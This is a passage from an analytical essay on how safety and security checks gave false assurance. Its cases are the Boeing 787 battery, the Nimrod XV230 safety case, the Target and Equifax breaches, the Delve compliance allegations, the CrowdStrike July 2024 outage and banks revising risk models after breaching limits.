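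Oversight of the factory had a similar gap. Thales audited GS Yuasa twice and found 11 problems, none directly related to making cells. Boeing relied on Thales and did no audits of its own before the fire. The FAA did none either, and automation played a small part in that. The agency used an automated process to choose which suppliers to evaluate, and it did not select GS Yuasa because FAA staff had classed the battery as a redundant system and not a critical component. The process may have worked exactly as designed, but because of one office's judgement about the battery, nobody from the FAA visited the factory.

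In 2014, a joint team from Boeing and the FAA reached a more favourable conclusion, finding that the 787 was soundly designed and that both organisations had effective processes for correcting problems before and after certification. The team was reviewing the whole aircraft, so its conclusion does not directly contradict the NTSB's findings about the battery. But Boeing and the FAA were judging their own work, and the NTSB held Boeing responsible for not requiring protection against the worst effects of a short circuit and the FAA responsible for not noticing the omission.

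Boeing's redesign relied less on the original assumption. The company added insulation between cells and put the battery in a steel enclosure with a duct to the outside of the aircraft. If runaway spreads again, the enclosure should contain it and the duct should vent the smoke.

### A safety case for an aircraft already in service

Unlike the 787's assessors, who were dealing with a new technology, the Nimrod's were assessing an ageing aircraft that the RAF already flew. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Investigators had to leave the crash site early because of enemy forces nearby, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, according to the executive summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

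The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent review of the accident, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009), and found that it had been avoidable. His task included examining how organisations compile safety cases in general, and he made 90 recommendations, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. He had no statutory powers, worked in Ministry of Defence premises and borrowed some of his staff from the ministry, but Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, thought that his conclusions and his willingness to name those at fault left no doubt about his independence.

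BAE Systems, a defence company, drew up the Nimrod's safety case with the ministry's project team, and another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's verdict that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". He wrote that it was full of errors and missed the key dangers, and he blamed incompetence, complacency and cynicism.

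Rae and Alexander recount that the safety case was supposed to provide structured evidence for "the high level of corporate confidence in the safety of the Nimrod aircraft". Haddon-Cave also wrote that the people producing it "embarked on the process believing the Nimrod type was safe".

Past service gave them some reason for that belief. But the RAF had modified the aircraft extensively and its parts had aged, so its earlier record was weaker evidence about its current condition. The record of GS Yuasa's industrial cells was similarly limited as evidence about the 787's battery.

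The belief also made the safety case weaker evidence, because the people who wrote it were less likely to look for a danger or report one. An independent adviser did not prevent this. A reviewer can check the listed hazards and still miss one that the writers never took seriously.

A pipeline with fixed limits might have made a bad result harder to explain away. But somebody would still have had to decide which hazards to check, and people who already believed the aircraft was safe would probably have made that choice too.

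### Rae and Alexander's seven conditions

Rae and Alexander looked for conditions that produce probative blindness in four cases: the 787 batteries, the space shuttle *Columbia*, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig and an Australian home insulation programme. The rig's blowout killed 11 people in 2010, and four workers died installing insulation in 2009 and 2010.

They listed the safety activities mentioned in the official reports and related documents. They then removed any that were never carried out, had no connection to the accident, or were not expected to reveal a problem. They also removed activities that alerted people to the danger but led to no effective response. They grouped what the reports said about the remaining activities into themes and arrived at seven conditions, which they present as cautious hypotheses.

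| Condition | Example from the four cases |
|---|---|
| Strong prior belief in safety | NASA had flown 111 successful shuttle missions before *Columbia*'s last flight |
| A shift from safety to compliance | Managers on Deepwater Horizon followed a generic decision tree and sent home a team that could have run another test of the well's cement |
| Success means finding no problems | NASA managers worried that the foam strike on *Columbia* would weaken the safety argument for later flights |
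| Desire for certainty and closure | Officials told an Australian minister about a "comprehensive risk assessment", but not that the outside consultants had only helped staff list the risks |
| Too little competence or information | An engineer who had used a damage-prediction program only twice applied it to a foam strike far outside its tested range |
| Separation from design or operations | Officials invited no electricians to a consultation on insulation work, and two installers were later electrocuted |
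| Difficulty responding to problems | Staff on the insulation programme treated its start date as non-negotiable |

The Nimrod case is a clear example of strong prior belief that a system is safe, and it also fits the idea that success means finding no problems. A team whose task is to support existing confidence has little to gain from finding a serious hazard. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" for a related reason. Rae and Alexander thought the new name would cause confusion, but agreed that how people describe such work affects what they look for.

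A desire for closure and a shift towards compliance are harder to test. Both would encourage people to finish the document without questioning whether the aircraft was safe, but so would a sincere belief that it was. To distinguish between these explanations, we would need to know how the team reacted when it found something worrying.

Haddon-Cave's charge of incompetence fits the condition about competence and information, but it doesn't establish whether the safety case's authors lacked the necessary skills and information or had them and worked carelessly. The condition about separation from design and operations fits least convincingly, because the ministry's own Nimrod team helped write the safety case. That team may still have been remote from the people who flew and repaired the aircraft.

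The Nimrod case also fits the condition of difficulty responding to problems, since a serious finding could have required expensive changes to aircraft the RAF was already using. But Rae and Alexander used the Nimrod to illustrate this condition, so the match is not an independent test of their list.

Haddon-Cave's verdict also conflicts with Rae and Alexander's method. They infer people's beliefs from their actions by assuming that people acted reasonably on what they believed, and they set aside wilful negligence. But Haddon-Cave blamed cynicism as well as complacency. If some of the people involved doubted the safety case and approved it anyway, the problem was partly dishonesty, and a more informative assessment would not have been enough to solve it.

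Rae and Alexander chose four accidents in which existing accounts treated mistaken beliefs as important, and they accepted the investigators' causal claims. They knew how each case had ended, which makes a missed warning look more obvious than it was. They did not compare these projects with similar ones that had no accident. They say the seven conditions are common in organisations that work with safety-critical systems, so finding them in a company does not show that its assessments are failing. They propose studying safety work where no accident has happened and counting how often it leads to a significant change in a design or operation.

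## Target and Equifax: certified and scanned before the breach

Unlike the 787's battery, which was assessed using a nail test that nobody repeated on the final design, the retailer Target and the credit-reporting company Equifax had security software running all the time. Thieves still stole enormous amounts of personal data from both. Target's software detected the attack, but staff did not act on its warnings. At Equifax, two checks reported nothing because neither examined what the attackers were using.

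### Target's certificate and its alarms

Shops that accept payment cards must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), the card industry's list of security requirements. In February 2014, Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan, told a Senate committee that the company had obtained its certificate of compliance in September 2013. He said Target also had firewalls, malware detection, intrusion detection and tools to prevent data loss.

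*A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a Senate Commerce Committee staff report, reconstructs the attack from press reports and outside experts' analyses because Target had not finished its own investigation. The attackers reportedly began by stealing a password from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor that logged in to Target's network for billing and project management. They entered the network on 12 November. By 30 November, they had put malware on most of Target's tills, where it copied card details as they passed unencrypted through the machines' memory.

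That same day, the Saturday after Thanksgiving, the attackers installed programs on one of Target's servers to send the stolen data out. FireEye, Target's malware detection system, raised an urgent alert, and it raised more when the attackers updated the programs on 2 and 3 December. Target's Symantec antivirus software had already flagged the same server around 28 November. The security team did not respond, and it had not allowed FireEye to delete malware automatically.

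The attackers began moving the data out on 2 December, so Target had about two days after the first FireEye alert to prevent the theft. Company officials testified that they knew nothing of the breach until the Department of Justice contacted them on 12 December.

The thieves took the details of about 40 million cards and the names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses of up to 70 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee gives a total of "as many as 110 million" customers, which would be too high if some people were in both groups.

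A director at the security company McAfee called the malware "absolutely unsophisticated", while an official at the Department of Homeland Security thought it "incredibly sophisticated". Either way, Target's software detected it. The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the committee's staff suggested that the security team might have taken it for a false alarm if the system raised alerts often. The staff didn't say how often it did, so we can't tell whether the team was careless or made a reasonable guess about an alert that looked like many others.

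The certificate covered only part of Target's network. Target told investors that an independent assessor had approved "the portion of our network that handles payment card information", but the contractor's password probably opened a billing system outside that portion. PCI DSS required a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, for remote access to the payment network, but the billing system was technically separate. A former manager said Target rarely asked its smaller contractors for a second proof.

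The attackers reportedly stole Fazio's password at least two months before they entered Target's network, so they may already have had it when the assessor certified Target. An inspection of the payment network would not have revealed the theft. An assessor could confirm that Target had installed malware detection, but it would have been much harder to check whether anyone would respond to an alert on a holiday weekend.

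### Equifax's notice, deadline and scan

Equifax collects consumers' credit histories and sells reports on them to lenders. *Data Protection* (2018), by the US Government Accountability Office, which carries out audits for Congress, describes how attackers got in through the website where people dispute errors in their credit reports. The site used Apache Struts, a common framework for web applications. On 8 March 2017, a government cybersecurity team publicised a flaw in Struts that let outsiders run commands on a server.

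Equifax sent the warning to its system administrators. Its former chief executive, Richard Smith, later told Congress that company policy gave them 48 hours to install the patch. But the mailing list was out of date, and the warning never reached the people responsible for patching the dispute site.

About a week later, Equifax scanned its network for the flaw and did not find it on the dispute site. Congressional investigators learned that the scan had searched the site's top-level folder, while the vulnerable software was in a subfolder. The scan should have caught the missed patch, but its clean result looked like confirmation that the administrators had done what the email asked.

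| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 March 2017 | The government team publicises the flaw |
| 10 March | Intruders find the unpatched site and confirm that they can run commands |
| Mid-March | Equifax's scan misses the flaw |
| 13 May | Attackers return to the site and begin the data theft |
| 29 July | Equifax renews an expired digital certificate and sees signs of the attack |
| 30 July | Equifax takes the site offline |
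| 7 September | Equifax announces that the breach affected about 143 million Americans |
| 2 October | Equifax raises its estimate to 145.5 million |
| 1 March 2018 | Equifax identifies 2.4 million more people, some of whom it had already counted |

The first intruders arrived two days after the public warning, so a team that met the 48-hour deadline could still have patched the site too late to keep them out. But those intruders took no data, and Equifax described the May theft as a separate incident. Patching the site at any time in the two months between the intrusions would probably have prevented the theft.

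The stolen records included names, birth dates, addresses, driver's licence numbers and Social Security numbers, which Americans use for tax and credit. The House Oversight Committee's *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018) puts the total at 148 million people, or 56% of American adults. GAO says "at least 145.5 million", because Equifax had not worked out how many of the last 2.4 million people it added were already in its count. The breach also affected nearly a million people outside the United States.

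### A monitor that inspected nothing

Equifax also had a device that inspected network traffic for signs of an attack. To inspect encrypted traffic, the device needed a valid digital certificate, which is an electronic credential that authenticates a server, not a certificate of compliance. The digital certificate had expired, so the device kept letting encrypted traffic through without inspecting it, and nobody noticed.

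The attackers used encrypted connections for 76 days and ran about 9,000 database queries, far more than normal operations required. They found a store of unencrypted usernames and passwords, which they used to move from the three databases connected to the dispute site to 48 unrelated ones. On 29 July, an administrator making routine checks renewed the certificate. Inspection resumed, and the administrator recognised signs of an intrusion. The device could probably have exposed the attack much earlier if it had been inspecting the traffic.

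The official accounts differ on how long the device had not been inspecting encrypted traffic. According to GAO, the certificate expired about ten months before the breach. According to the House report, as quoted by Tech Monitor, the device had been inactive for 19 months. Counting to the end of the breach instead of its start would explain only two or three months of the difference. By both accounts, the certificate expired well before May 2017, so the device inspected none of the attackers' encrypted traffic.

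Both accounts have limitations. GAO relied on documents and interviews from Equifax and did not verify the company's security controls. Equifax disputed the House report, complaining of "significant inaccuracies" and saying it had been given only a few hours to review it, according to CBS News' *Equifax data breach was "entirely preventable," congressional report finds*. The failed scan and the expired certificate are better supported, because Equifax officials described both to GAO.

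Engineers who install such a device must decide what it does when it can't inspect traffic. If it blocks the traffic, customers lose access to the website, so somebody will probably fix the fault within hours. If it lets the traffic through, the website keeps working and the fault can last for a year. A separate alarm that goes off when inspection stops avoids both problems, provided that someone responds to it.

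### "No problem found" and "not looked at"

A monitor that inspects no connections reports zero alerts, just like one that inspects ten million and finds nothing suspicious. If the dashboard shows only the number of alerts, staff can't tell which of the two they have.

| Check | What staff could see | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Equifax's patching notice | No report of an unpatched dispute site | The people responsible for the site never got the notice |
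| Equifax's scan | No flaw on the dispute site | The scan searched the wrong folder |
| Equifax's traffic inspection | No alerts from encrypted traffic | The device was not inspecting it |
| Target's malware detection | Several urgent alerts | The software found the malware and staff did not respond |

The first three rows are failures to look, and Equifax's staff could have taken each of them as a sign that nothing was wrong. When a device raises no alerts for a year, people can easily assume that the network it monitors is safe. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted in Tech Monitor, pointed out that expired certificates had left 67 of Equifax's web applications unable to generate intrusion alerts for almost two years. He argued that companies need a process for noticing when alerts stop.

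One simple improvement is to report how much a check examined alongside what it found. "0 alerts, 0 connections inspected" would have looked wrong to anyone who knew that the dispute site was busy. This would have helped less with the scan, which could have accurately reported examining many folders. Equifax needed a separate list of every place it used Struts to discover that the scan had missed one, and the people who didn't get the notice were probably among those who knew where Struts was used.

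Target's software was already monitoring the right systems, so greater coverage would not have helped. A check can also examine the right thing and wrongly approve it, as happened with an update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024. Counting what a check examined can therefore reveal that a monitor is idle, but not whether it would detect an attack.

### Whether any breach could count against the standard

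The card industry already had an explanation for breaches at certified companies like Target. In 2009, Ellen Richey, Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, said that investigators had yet to find a company that complied with PCI DSS at the time of its breach. On this view, a certified company that suffers a breach must have either stopped complying after its assessment or been certified by mistake.

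A company that passes an assessment in September may no longer meet every requirement in November, because staff leave and engineers change the network. Verizon, which assesses companies against PCI DSS and investigates breaches, reported in 2015 that fewer than a third of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing.

But this also makes the certificate less useful. A bank that looked at Target's certificate in November wanted to know whether its customers' cards were safe then. If companies often fall out of compliance within months, the certificate is weak evidence that they were safe, however good the standard may be.

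The larger difficulty is that investigators judge compliance after the breach. They know how the attackers got in and can look for the requirement that should have stopped them. PCI DSS has more than 200 detailed requirements, which makes such a requirement easier to find.

Suppose a typical company meets each of 200 requirements 99% of the time, and that lapses are independent. On any given day, there is only about a 13% chance that it meets all 200. A thorough inspection would then find about 87% of companies non-compliant, including companies that had never been breached. Even if compliance gave no protection, investigators would have about a one-in-four chance of finding ten breached companies in a row non-compliant. If companies met each requirement only 98% of the time, the chance of finding fifty in a row non-compliant would be about 41%.

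These figures are illustrative, and real lapses tend to occur together. But finding that every breached company was non-compliant means little unless we know how many other companies would have passed the same inspection.

A second problem is that a breach can itself become the main evidence of non-compliance. An assessor could reasonably have treated Target's billing system as outside the payment network, and so not subject to the rule about a second proof of identity. But PCI DSS also covered the rest of a company's network if the company had not properly isolated its card systems. If the attackers did move from the billing system to the tills, an investigator could conclude that the isolation was inadequate, that the rule had therefore applied to the billing system all along, and that Target had broken it.

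That conclusion might be correct, but the committee's staff made a weaker claim. They listed requirements that could have helped, such as removing default accounts and monitoring important system files, but did not establish which ones Target had broken. If investigators are always allowed to infer a broken rule from a successful attack, no breach can count as evidence against the standard or the industry's claim about it.

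A breach could count against the claim under stricter conditions, for example if attackers exploited a previously unknown flaw at a company whose records showed it met every requirement that morning. The industry would have to specify in advance which records would be enough to clear a company. It could also give assessors the records of breached and unbreached companies, up to the day before each breach, without telling them which had been breached. If the assessors passed some of the breached companies, the claim would be false.

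### Compliance and average risk

The industry's better defence is that compliance makes a breach less likely without ruling it out. Target's breach is consistent with that claim, since some compliant companies will still suffer breaches, just as some people who wear seat belts die in crashes. Testing the claim requires comparing breach rates at compliant and non-compliant companies.

There is some evidence in favour of compliance. Verizon reported in 2010 that companies with breaches were about half as likely to comply with PCI DSS as its ordinary assessment clients. Suppose, for example, that 20% of ordinary clients and 10% of breached companies complied. If the clients were typical of all companies, compliant companies would suffer breaches at about 44% of the rate of non-compliant ones.

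That would be a substantial benefit, but the comparison can't establish that PCI DSS caused it. A company with a large security budget is more likely to comply and to have good defences that the standard doesn't require. Companies that pay Verizon for an assessment may differ from those that call it after an attack. Verizon's investigators also knew which companies had been breached, and Verizon sold compliance services. The standard's protective effect could be strong or much smaller.

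It also concerns compliance at the time of a breach, whereas customers and banks see only a certificate from some earlier date. To measure how well the certificate predicts security, researchers would have to follow certified companies and similar uncertified ones from that date and compare the number of breaches in each group. Target would belong to the certified group whatever investigators later concluded about its compliance. Its breach alone would be too little evidence to condemn the standard, but it would count, whereas under the industry's original defence it does not.

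### Allegations about automated compliance evidence

Companies have also begun to produce compliance evidence automatically. Businesses that buy software often ask the seller for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses the seller's security controls, or for certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Delve, an American start-up, sells a platform that helps companies obtain these documents quickly.

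In March 2026, the anonymous Substack post *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026) accused the company Delve of faking compliance. The writer alleged that Delve produced false evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for firms that approved them without a real review, and skipped major requirements while telling clients they were 100% compliant. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, treats these claims as unproven.

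Delve disputes the accusations. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the company attributes the similarities between its clients' reports to standard industry templates. Inc. also reports that several clients, including the software companies Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced they were moving to rival platforms. They may have believed the accusations or decided that their own customers would no longer trust a Delve report.

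Templates could plausibly explain some similarities. Two small software companies that use the same cloud provider will have many of the same controls, and an auditor has no reason to describe them differently. Templates would not explain identical test evidence, such as the same access log in the files of two unrelated companies. So the dispute depends more on whether the evidence behind each report came from the company it names than on how alike the reports are.

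If the allegations are true, a buyer who received one of these reports, like an Equifax manager looking at a silent monitor, had a clean result with no inspection behind it. In the buyer's case, somebody would have created the false impression deliberately. A count of completed checks would not expose this, because anyone willing to invent the evidence could also invent the count. The buyer would need to see some of the original records, or have a few tests repeated by an auditor whom neither Delve nor its client had chosen. IANS warns that if the certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable.

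## CrowdStrike, July 2024: an update that passed its validator

CrowdStrike is an American security company whose Falcon software runs on customers' computers and monitors them for signs of an attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out an update that crashed Windows machines. CrowdStrike's validator had examined the faulty update and approved it, whereas Equifax's scan never examined the vulnerable software. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

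Many of those machines ran essential services. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and some emergency call centres lost their dispatch systems. *An Outage Strikes* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025), the record of a September 2024 hearing, cites an insurer's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed could not restart properly. At first, staff had to go to each one and delete the file by hand. About 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online by 29 July.

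### Software releases and content updates

CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. It occasionally releases a new version of the sensor, the program that runs on each machine. Much more often, it sends a content update, a data file that tells the installed sensor what to look for. When attackers adopt a new technique, an engineer can write a rule describing it and send the rule to every sensor without changing the program.

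According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), each new sensor version went through automated and manual tests, then ran on the company's own computers, then went to early adopters and finally to everyone else. CrowdStrike released content updates 10 to 12 times a day. A program called the Content Validator checked each file, and CrowdStrike then sent it to all customers at once. Customers could choose to stay one or two sensor versions behind, but they had no similar choice about content updates.

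In *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, Meyers (2024), a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, explained the difference to Congress by saying that content has to change quickly because threats do. He added at the hearing that the company had not treated content as code because it was only configuration information. But part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error crashes the whole machine. A data file that leads kernel software to read the wrong memory can therefore be as destructive as bad code.

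### Twenty-one fields and twenty inputs

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to version 7.11 of the sensor, released on 28 February 2024. That version added a template for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. A template works like a form with a fixed number of fields, which engineers fill in to make a rule. When a program creates a named pipe, the sensor collects a list of facts about the event and compares them with the rule's fields.

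The file that defined the template gave it 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 facts. A field can contain a specific pattern or a wildcard, which matches anything. The mismatch was harmless until a rule had a specific pattern in the last field, because the sensor didn't need to look up the missing fact to match a wildcard.

| Date in 2024 | Test or release | Why the fault stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
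| Before 28 February | Twelve automated test cases | All of them had a wildcard in the last field |
| 5 March | Stress test on a range of systems | The test rule matched any value |
| 5 March to 24 April | Four rules sent to customers | All of them had a wildcard in the last field |
| 19 July | Validator's check of two new rules | It checked them against the definition, which had 21 fields |

A rule that matches everything is sensible in a stress test because it shows whether the template slows machines down or produces too many alerts, but it also kept this test from reaching the fault. Microsoft also certified each Windows version of the sensor, but those tests used the content files that existed at the time, so they could not cover a rule that CrowdStrike wrote later.

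One of the two rules sent on 19 July had a specific pattern in its last field, so the sensor looked for the 21st item in a list of 20. It read the memory past the end of the list and treated the contents as the address of the missing data. The address was invalid, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had designed this part of the sensor to cope with faulty content but had not included a check that the requested item existed.

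### A validator with the same mistake

The Content Validator compared each new rule with the template's definition. This rule passed because both had 21 fields. The tool engineers used to write rules took its list of fields from the same definition, so an engineer could fill in a 21st field and the validator would confirm that it existed. Neither program checked how many facts the sensor supplied.

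CrowdStrike calls this a logic error in the validator, but the validator correctly found that the rule matched the definition. A more careful comparison of the two would have given the same result, because the mismatch was between the definition and the sensor, which the validator's designers had assumed agreed.

CrowdStrike's lasting repair was to make the sensor supply 21 facts, so the rule had used a field that was supposed to work. Meyers's testimony to Congress suggests instead that the rule was at fault, because he said the update "contained an extra input for which there was no defined action". He also said that the validation checks had missed a mismatch "which had not occurred before", although the mismatch had been in the released sensor for nearly five months without causing a crash.

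Any validator can have this problem if its designers take their standard of correctness from the same source as the thing it checks. A spelling checker whose dictionary came from one writer's old drafts would accept that writer's habitual misspellings. To catch the fault in July, CrowdStrike needed a check that did not depend on the definition, such as counting the facts the sensor supplied or loading the new rule into a working sensor.

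CrowdStrike had run the template's first rule on test machines, but it relied on the validator for later ones. A machine that loaded the faulty file crashed the next time Windows notified the sensor of relevant activity, so testing the file on one ordinary machine would very probably have revealed the fault quickly.

### Why the earlier successes said nothing about this fault

CrowdStrike says it trusted the update because of the tests it had run before the template's first use in March, its confidence in the validator, and the success of the earlier rules. The tests, the validator and the earlier rules would all have given the same good result whether the sensor supplied 20 facts or 21, so they were not three independent pieces of evidence that the update was safe.

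None of the four earlier rules had a specific pattern in the last field, so their success did not change the probability of a mismatch there, however many machines had run them. They did provide evidence about other things, such as whether the template slowed machines down. Their success naturally increased confidence in the template as a whole, including the field that nobody had used.

The validator had a longer record. Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security that it had been in place for over a decade and that, to his knowledge, this problem had never appeared before. At 10 to 12 updates a day, ten years would amount to about 40,000 updates. Ten years without such a crash is still compatible with a true rate of about one every three years, under the statistical rule that applied to GS Yuasa's battery cells. The rule also assumes that future updates will resemble past ones,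 and the first update to use a new field did not.

Representative Carlos Gimenez asked at the hearing whether somebody had failed to follow the company's process. Meyers said no, explaining that the update had passed and that the problem was in the process itself. The committee also asked about a report by the news site Semafor in which almost two dozen former employees said that CrowdStrike put speed ahead of quality. The company denied that a lack of quality control had caused the outage.

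The hearing did not settle whether engineers were under too much pressure. An unhurried team following the same process would have released the same update, so haste isn't needed to explain the failure. With more time, someone might have written a test for every field, but the process did not require one.

### Sending the update to everyone at once

In a staged rollout, a company releases an update to a small group of machines, checks that they keep working, and then releases it to larger groups. CrowdStrike did this with new sensors but not with content, which Meyers said it sent to every customer "in one session". If the company had started with 1% of the 8.5 million machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed. Starting with its own computers would probably have prevented crashes on any customer's machine.

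A staged rollout can catch faults that nobody thought to test for, which a validator rarely does, but only if somebody notices them. A crashed machine may be unable to report the crash, so the people watching the first group have to treat missing reports as a warning. A rollout also works best for faults that appear quickly and obviously. If a new rule fails to recognise an attack, every machine keeps running and the rule passes each stage.

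Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out that the security company Symantec had crashed its customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007, and had then begun releasing updates in stages. Meyers said he did not believe that treating content updates as code was an industry standard. He may have been right, but security companies had known about the danger since 2007.

In October 2024, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners advised manufacturers to put all changes to code and configuration through a series of well-defined phases. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024), a co-author of the guidance, referred to the CrowdStrike outage when introducing it.

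### Which changes would have caught the fault

CrowdStrike made several changes within weeks and added others over the following year. Some would have exposed the mismatch before the update reached customers, while others mainly reduce the harm if a faulty update is released.

| Change | Effect on a fault like this one |
|---|---|
| Checking that each template and the sensor agree on the number of inputs when engineers build the sensor | Catches it before the sensor's release |
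| Testing every field with a specific pattern | Catches it before the sensor's release |
| Testing every new rule in the sensor's own software | Catches it before the update |
| Making the validator reject rules that use more inputs than the sensor supplies | Catches it before the update, if the count comes from the sensor |
| Making the sensor check that an item exists before reading it | Prevents the crash but leaves the mismatch |
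| Releasing content in stages | Probably catches it on CrowdStrike's own machines, and otherwise limits the damage |
| Letting customers delay updates or stay on one version of the content | Limits the damage |
| Making sensors detect repeated crashes and recover automatically | Limits the damage |

The new validator check would repeat the original mistake if it still took the number of inputs from the definition file.

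CrowdStrike also reported that its build-time check found no other template with the wrong number of inputs, so its claim that this particular fault cannot recur is credible. But a different shared assumption could still cause a failure. Suppose the definition and the sensor both have 21 fields but list two of them in a different order. The counts would match, and the rule would compare the wrong values. Running the rule on a test machine would reveal the error only if engineers also checked that it detected the intended attack.

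With the check that prevents the crash, the sensor skips a missing item and the computer keeps running, but the rule may detect nothing. For a hospital, that is far better than a crash, but the sensor needs to report the error, or nobody will know about the gap in the hospital's protection.

CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes the automatic recovery system and a new laboratory that tests thousands of combinations of hardware and software. The laboratory should help with faults that appear only on certain machines, but the July fault did not depend on an unusual combination. The post gives no count of the faulty updates that the new measures have stopped. Such a count would be better evidence than a list of the measures.

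The sensor still uses the kernel. Meyers agreed at the hearing that a crash outside the kernel would affect only one application, but he argued that security software needs kernel access to see what is happening on a machine and to prevent attackers from switching the software off. The company has since said it will consider moving functions out of the kernel if protection does not suffer.

### The cost of slower checks

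CrowdStrike's main defence of its rapid updates is that delay leaves customers exposed. Meyers told the committee that threats sometimes change minute by minute and that customers who postpone updates go without the latest protection. The Equifax breach supports this argument. The first intruders arrived two days after the public warning, so a security update that spent a week in testing could easily come too late.

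As a rough calculation, suppose that CrowdStrike's old process would cause a $5.4 billion outage once every ten years, or once in about 40,000 updates. Preventing it would then be worth about $135,000 per update. Extra checking would be worthwhile if the delay cost all of CrowdStrike's customers together less than that per update on average. Delaying a rule that stops an attack already under way could cost far more than delaying a routine one.

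CrowdStrike says the 19 July update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. That data might have helped the company stop later attacks, but the update was not an obvious emergency, and delaying it by a few hours would probably have done customers little harm.

The most useful checks would also have added little or no delay. Engineers could have compared the number of inputs in February, months before anyone wrote the faulty rule. Loading the rule onto a few test machines would have delayed the update only briefly.

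A staged rollout requires waiting, and CrowdStrike now lets its customers make much of the decision about how long to wait. They can send new content to their test machines first and to their most important systems later. Meyers said the company cannot override those settings, even for an urgent threat. A hospital that delays updates to protect itself from CrowdStrike's mistakes will also wait longer for protection from a new attack.

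## JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank: risk models changed after limits were breached

CrowdStrike's faulty update passed every check, but two American banks, JPMorgan Chase in 2012 and Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in 2022, exceeded limits they had set on their own measures of risk. Each bank then changed the model behind a measure. The reported risk fell, while the bank's actual positions stayed as risky as before or became riskier. JPMorgan went on to lose about $6.2 billion, and SVB collapsed in March 2023.

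A breached limit can be a false alarm, so changing the model afterwards is sometimes justified. Whether it was justified here depends partly on how well a bank can test such a model.

### Value at risk and the traffic-light test

Value at risk (VaR) is an estimate of how much a bank could lose on its current positions over a set period, at a set confidence level. If a trading desk has a one-day VaR of $10 million at 99% confidence, it should lose more than $10 million on only about one trading day in a hundred. VaR does not measure how large the loss will be on that day, so a loss of $11 million and a loss of $500 million count the same.

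A VaR limit works as a gate, because a desk that exceeds it has to cut its positions or get permission to keep them. The limit is useful only if the VaR figure is roughly right, so banks also run a backtest, which compares each day's VaR with the profit or loss that followed. A day when the loss exceeds the VaR is called an exception.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, made the backtest part of its rules. Under its *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996), regulators count the exceptions over the latest 250 trading days, about a year. An accurate 99% model produces two or three exceptions on average in that time.

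| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3 | None |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 3.4 to 3.85 | The bank pays the increase unless it can show that its model is sound |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | The regulator presumes that the model is faulty and investigates |

Regulators use the multiplier to convert VaR into the capital a bank must hold against trading losses. A bank whose model understates VaR can therefore hold less capital, and the committee set the increases to roughly cancel that advantage.

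A green result is fairly weak evidence that a model is accurate. Suppose a model's true coverage is 98%, so that losses exceed its VaR twice as often as they should. The chance of a green result is the chance of four exceptions or fewer:

P(green) = Σ C(250, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(250 − *k*), for *k* from 0 to 4

The five terms are 0.6%, 3.3%, 8.3%, 14.0% and 17.7%, which add up to 43.9%. The next table gives the chance for other models. It also shows how far each one understates VaR if daily results follow a normal distribution.

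| True coverage | Chance of a green result | Understatement of VaR |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89.2% | None |
| 98% | 43.9% | 12% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 19% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 25% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 29% |

If one model in ten has 98% coverage and the rest are accurate, a green result lowers the probability that a model is inaccurate from 10% to about 5%. The committee wrote that accepting models in the green zone leaves only a small chance of accepting an inaccurate one. Its figures support that for models with 95% or 96% coverage, but not for models with 98% coverage.

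A stricter test that rejected every model with three or more exceptions would pass only 12.2% of models with 98% coverage, but it would also reject 45.7% of accurate models. The committee acknowledged that no single threshold avoids both errors, so it created a yellow zone. It also argued that a limited test was better than relying on judgement alone.

All these probabilities assume that exceptions are independent, so that an exception on Monday does not make one on Tuesday more likely. In real markets, large losses often come close together. Suppose a model covers 99.5% of days in calm years and 92% in turbulent ones, and that one year in five is turbulent. Its average coverage is 98%, but it gets a green result in about 99% of calm years. A bank could get green results for several years in a row and learn very little about how the model performs in a turbulent year.

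The Basel Committee has since replaced the 1996 document, but the version of its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* effective from January 2022 still covers backtesting.

### Three explanations for a lower figure

When a bank changes a risk model after breaching a limit and the risk figure falls, there are at least three possible explanations. The bank may have honestly replaced a wrong model with a better one. It may have looked for a correction because the limit had been breached, and accepted a weaker case for the change than it otherwise would have. Or it may be concealing a known risk or loss from people entitled to know about it.

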